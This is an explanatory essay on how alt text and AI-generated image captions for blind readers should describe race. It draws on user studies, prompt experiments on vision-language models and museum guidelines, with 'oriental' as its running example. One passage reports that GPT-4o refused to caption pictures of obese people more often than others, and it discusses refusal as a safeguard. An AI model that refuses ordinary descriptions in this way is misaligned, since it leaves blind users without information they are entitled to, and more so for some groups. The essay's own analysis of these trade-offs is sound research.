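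Blind readers who don't know the person in a photo can't check the person's appearance as a sighted reader can. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) asked 28 blind and low-vision people what they wanted from image descriptions on seven kinds of source, such as news sites, shops and dating sites. On five of the seven, at least one participant wanted to know about race or diversity. One hoped to hold news outlets accountable for racial profiling, and another wanted to know if a company's board was "a bunch of white guys". In interviews by Bennett and colleagues, 19 of the 25 participants wanted to know what people looked like when identity was the topic of conversation. One participant, Kai, had joined a large training group where everyone posted a photo. Members of a group for people of color saw Kai's photo and sent an invitation, but Kai had no similar way to find them.

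Some participants also thought that people assume a person is white unless told otherwise. If they are right, the description "a woman selling oranges" gives many readers a false picture when the woman is not white.

A sensible compromise is to mention race only when it is relevant to the picture's purpose. Human editors can usually judge that, but a captioning system that receives only the picture has no way to determine whether it will illustrate a recipe or an article about attacks on Asian Americans.

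### Describing what is visible

Of the 25 participants, 24 preferred concrete details, such as skin tone and hairstyle, to a racial label when the describer can't confirm how someone identifies. The usual reason, given by Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who has advised museums, is that a describer can see skin color but has to infer ethnicity. Concrete details let readers draw their own conclusions, much as sighted people do, and leave it to the person in the picture to name their own group.

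The approach has problems even for people it suits fairly well. Hoang, a participant, asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived color. Others worried that "light" and "dark" encourage colorism, prejudice based on how dark a person's skin is.

Describing skin tone works less well for many of the people whom English speakers used to call "oriental". "Light-skinned" fits many women in both Seoul and Stockholm, so a reader who assumes that people are white will still do so. To suggest East Asian ancestry, the caption would have to mention the woman's eyes or the shape of her face, and the stock phrases for those are not neutral. "Almond-shaped", for example, is on one of Howard and colleagues' word lists for young Asians.

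*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general form of this objection. It argues that features such as eye shape seem worth mentioning only because people have used them to sort one another into groups. It also points out that a reader who gets very few details may put too much weight on each. If a caption mentions only a person and red nail polish, the reader may take the polish as a sign of gender. A silk robe could suggest race in the same way.

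The figure of 24 out of 25 is weaker evidence here than it looks. The lead researcher recruited participants through personal contacts, including leaders of activist groups. Only three of the 25 were Asian American, and two more described themselves as Indian. Nobody asked the participants to compare actual captions of East Asian people.

### Using a current group name

"Asian" is short and immediately tells a blind reader what most sighted readers would conclude. Two participants thought that a sighted describer who makes an assumption about someone's identity should share it, because leaving it out withholds information from blind people. *Erasure or over-exposure?* (Fryer, 2023) makes a related point about theater, where blind listeners need to tell performers apart and the differences often involve race, age or body shape.

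But the describer may be guessing. Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that others had misdescribed their race or gender, and 13 said it had seriously affected them. Those 13 included nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants but only four of the 17 people of color. In this small group, wrong guesses about race seem to have done less harm than wrong guesses about gender.

A blind reader usually can't catch the mistake. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which six blind people read 14 tweets with machine-written captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. Although the participants had been warned about errors, they tended to invent explanations for captions that didn't fit. One caption described Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage as a man doing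 a skateboard trick. A participant who said they trusted captions only half the time would probably have shared the tweet as a picture of a skateboarder.

The team then tested different wordings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some saw captions that stressed how likely the software was to be right ("I'm really confident"), and others saw captions that stressed how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a small chance I could be wrong"). When captions clashed with the tweet, average trust was 2.0 out of 3 with the confident wording and 1.8 with the doubtful wording. When captions fit the tweet, the wording made no difference.

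The experiment didn't involve race, but it suggests that a warning would do little to help readers spot a wrong racial label. A caption that mentions a skateboarder doesn't match a politician's tweet, but "an Asian woman" fits almost any text about a market, even when the label is wrong.

Users have since become more skeptical. In a two-week diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez and Collins, 2024), 16 blind and low-vision people rated their trust in an app's descriptions at 2.43 out of 4 on average. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) found that blind people often check descriptions by touching the object, asking a sighted person or trying another app. These methods work well for identifying a mug but poorly for identifying someone's ancestry, because a sighted person would also be guessing.

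If a caption has to include a guess, "a woman who appears East Asian" is better than "an Asian woman". "Appears" marks the description as an impression, and "East Asian" is clearer in Britain, where "Asian" usually suggests South Asian.

### Repeating what the person or a source says

Participants in the study by Bennett and colleagues always wanted to be described in the words they used for themselves. For one photograph, the researchers suggest wording that depends on what the describer and the reader know. If the describer knows how the person identifies, the caption can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person". If not, it might say "a person with darker skin" instead. For readers who know the person well, the name "Leila" could be enough.

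Some people choose an outdated term for themselves. Jayne Tsuchiyama, for example, calls herself "Oriental". A caption could quote the word and attribute it to her. Without the attribution, readers would take the word for the describer's own.

However, most pictures come with no such statement, and people change their wording to suit the audience. Several participants called themselves "brown" or "Black" in their own communities but switched to "person of color" in mostly white or professional settings. Software that copies a word from one page to another may therefore use it where the person wouldn't. Some participants also feared that if such statements became expected, minorities would feel pressured to reveal more than they wanted to.

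Hanley and colleagues consider a system that uses face recognition to identify someone and then draws on details that person has shared elsewhere. This could let more descriptions use people's own statements about themselves, but the researchers warn that it could also leave people with an unpleasant choice between letting software identify them and letting it guess.

Software can also take information from the web page around a picture. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) had 12 blind and low-vision people compare descriptions written with and without that context. A page about Linh Tran might include her name and background. But an antique dealer's page might include the phrase "oriental lady" for a figure in a photograph, and software that relies on the page's text could repeat it.

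For the orange seller, whose background nobody has recorded, the best default is probably "a woman selling oranges", with "who appears East Asian" added when race matters to the page or the reader asks. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 descriptions that users of the app Be My AI had posted online, 15 of which came with follow-up questions. Ordinary alt text can't answer questions, so its author has to decide in advance whether to mention race.

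### Changing the wording as the system writes

Developers can also intervene when the system produces a caption, by replacing a word in the finished text, adding an instruction to the prompt or having the system refuse. Unlike filtering the training data, these methods don't require retraining.

The simplest option is to replace every "oriental" with "Asian", which takes a few lines of code. This works for "an oriental woman selling oranges" but not for the invented captions below.

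| Before | After | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "An oriental woman in Cairo" | "An Asian woman in Cairo" | Many readers will picture someone Chinese or Japanese |
| "A shop with the sign 'Oriental Foods'" | "A shop with the sign 'Asian Foods'" | The sign has different words |
| "*Man in Oriental Costume*, by Rembrandt" | "*Man in Asian Costume*, by Rembrandt" | A search for the new title may not find the painting |
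| "A submissive oriental woman" | "A submissive Asian woman" | The stereotype remains |

The Cairo caption is a realistic worry, because one model that Howard and colleagues tested favored "oriental" for Middle Eastern women. The sign matters because text was one of the few things that participants in Stangl and colleagues' study wanted described on all seven kinds of source. Many captions may contain no outdated term to replace. InstructBLIP's list for young Asians, for example, includes "geisha" and "chopsticks" but not "oriental".

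A developer could avoid the worst errors by leaving quotations and titles unchanged and having the model check the image again before it rewrites a phrase about a person.

An instruction can cover more than one word. Howard and colleagues added five instructions to their prompts, including one that said people should not be judged by race, gender, age or body type. They again measured the gap in toxicity between the most and least toxic responses within each matched set of pictures. The table shows the gap that one set in ten exceeded when they asked for five keywords about a person's characteristics. The pictures varied in body type and gender, not race.

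| Model | No instruction | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The instruction that worked best for three of the five models cut the gap in each by nearly half or more, but it hardly affected BakLLaVA. In LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model, every instruction widened the gap. The results also varied with the question and the kind of picture. Howard and colleagues conclude that no single instruction is likely to work everywhere.

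A ban on one word is easier to follow than a request to be fair, so the instruction "do not call people oriental" might work more reliably. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured toxicity, not how often the word appeared. A developer could easily test this by captioning the same pictures with and without the ban and searching the captions for the word.

A system can avoid a bad caption by refusing to give one. The lead of Facebook's automatic alt text project defended this approach, saying that in some cases "no data is better than bad data." Parker, a participant in a study by Bennett and colleagues, took the opposite view: "I favor something rather than nothing."

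Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o refused more often when pictures showed obese people, and Howard and colleagues point out that this makes the model's usefulness depend on who is in the picture. They report no such gap by race. But if a safeguard blocked every caption containing "oriental", and the model used the word mainly about Asian people, blind users would lose descriptions mainly of Asian people. The system should write another caption instead.

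### When the old wording is evidence

Museums and archives have reasons to keep some offensive words in their records. Suppose an archive has a 1901 photograph from a human zoo whose original caption calls the people in it "savages". A historian studying how showmen advertised the exhibition needs the exact words, and if an archivist replaces them, a search for the original term no longer finds the photograph. But if the archive uses the same caption as alt text, a blind visitor hears the showmen's insult and learns almost nothing about the people.

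An archive can keep both the old text and the new by separating them. The record for Rembrandt's painting could give *Man in Oriental Costume* as its title, describe "a man in a turban" in the alt text and explain the word "Oriental" in a note. The title applies "Oriental" to the costume, so even a describer who accepts the title's wording has no reason to call the man Oriental.

Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, offers short and long descriptions of its images, according to Hanley and colleagues. Screen readers start with the short description, and visitors can choose to hear the long one. An explanation of an old title would fit well in the long description, where it wouldn't delay people who only want to know what the picture shows.

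The European project DE-BIAS applies a similar idea to catalog records. It built a vocabulary of contentious terms in five languages and software that finds the terms in records and shows an explanation of why they may offend. The software will sometimes flag innocent uses, since Italian is one of the languages and *orientale* often just means "eastern". But a mistaken flag does much less damage than a mistaken deletion, because it leaves the record unchanged.

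For new descriptions, Cooper Hewitt's guidelines recommend that blind visitors generally hear about anything sighted visitors can see. They recommend using emoji skin tone names, such as "Medium-Dark Skin Tone", and allow "Asian" or "African" when someone has verified the person's ethnicity. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago has similar rules but describes its guidance on race as still in development. Cooper Hewitt also tells staff to review their lists of terms regularly, which is wise because "Oriental" was once a respectable word and laws have since removed it.

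These rules suit institutions with time to check. The Chicago museum has about 2,500 works, while Facebook users were uploading about 350 million images a day. An archive that uses captioning software on thousands of uncataloged photographs is closer to Facebook's position. It could tell the software to quote any original caption exactly, label it as historical and describe the people in current words. A person should still check photographs like those from human zoos, for which Midjourney repeated the old insults.

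### What developers allow

Facebook didn't publish its rules for describing people, so Hanley and colleagues pieced them together from its research paper, blog posts and press coverage. The company started with the 200 things that annotators had most often picked out in a large sample of photos. It then dropped 103, including words for gender and vague adjectives such as "young", and kept 97.

Facebook's research paper on its image description system doesn't mention race. A representative told reporters that the system might name race if its confidence was well above the usual minimum of 80%. For some sensitive tags, the minimum was 98%. Even if the system was right 98% of the time, it would mislabel 70,000 images a day if 1% of Facebook's 350 million daily images received a racial tag.

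Other companies' rules at the time mostly concerned gender. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labeling service in 2020 because appearance doesn't establish gender, while Amazon's service still guessed male or female in April 2021. The companies may have changed these rules since then.

Some later tools do name ethnicity. Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and report that it used descriptions such as "East Asian". Eight of the 14 had problems with how the app described people's identities, but these mainly concerned gender and age.

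Facebook's confidence rule determines whether a description mentions race, but not which word it uses. Facebook could control the wording because its alt text used a fixed list of tags. A model that writes whole sentences could classify a woman as East Asian with 98% confidence and still output the word "oriental", so its developer needs a separate rule about wording.
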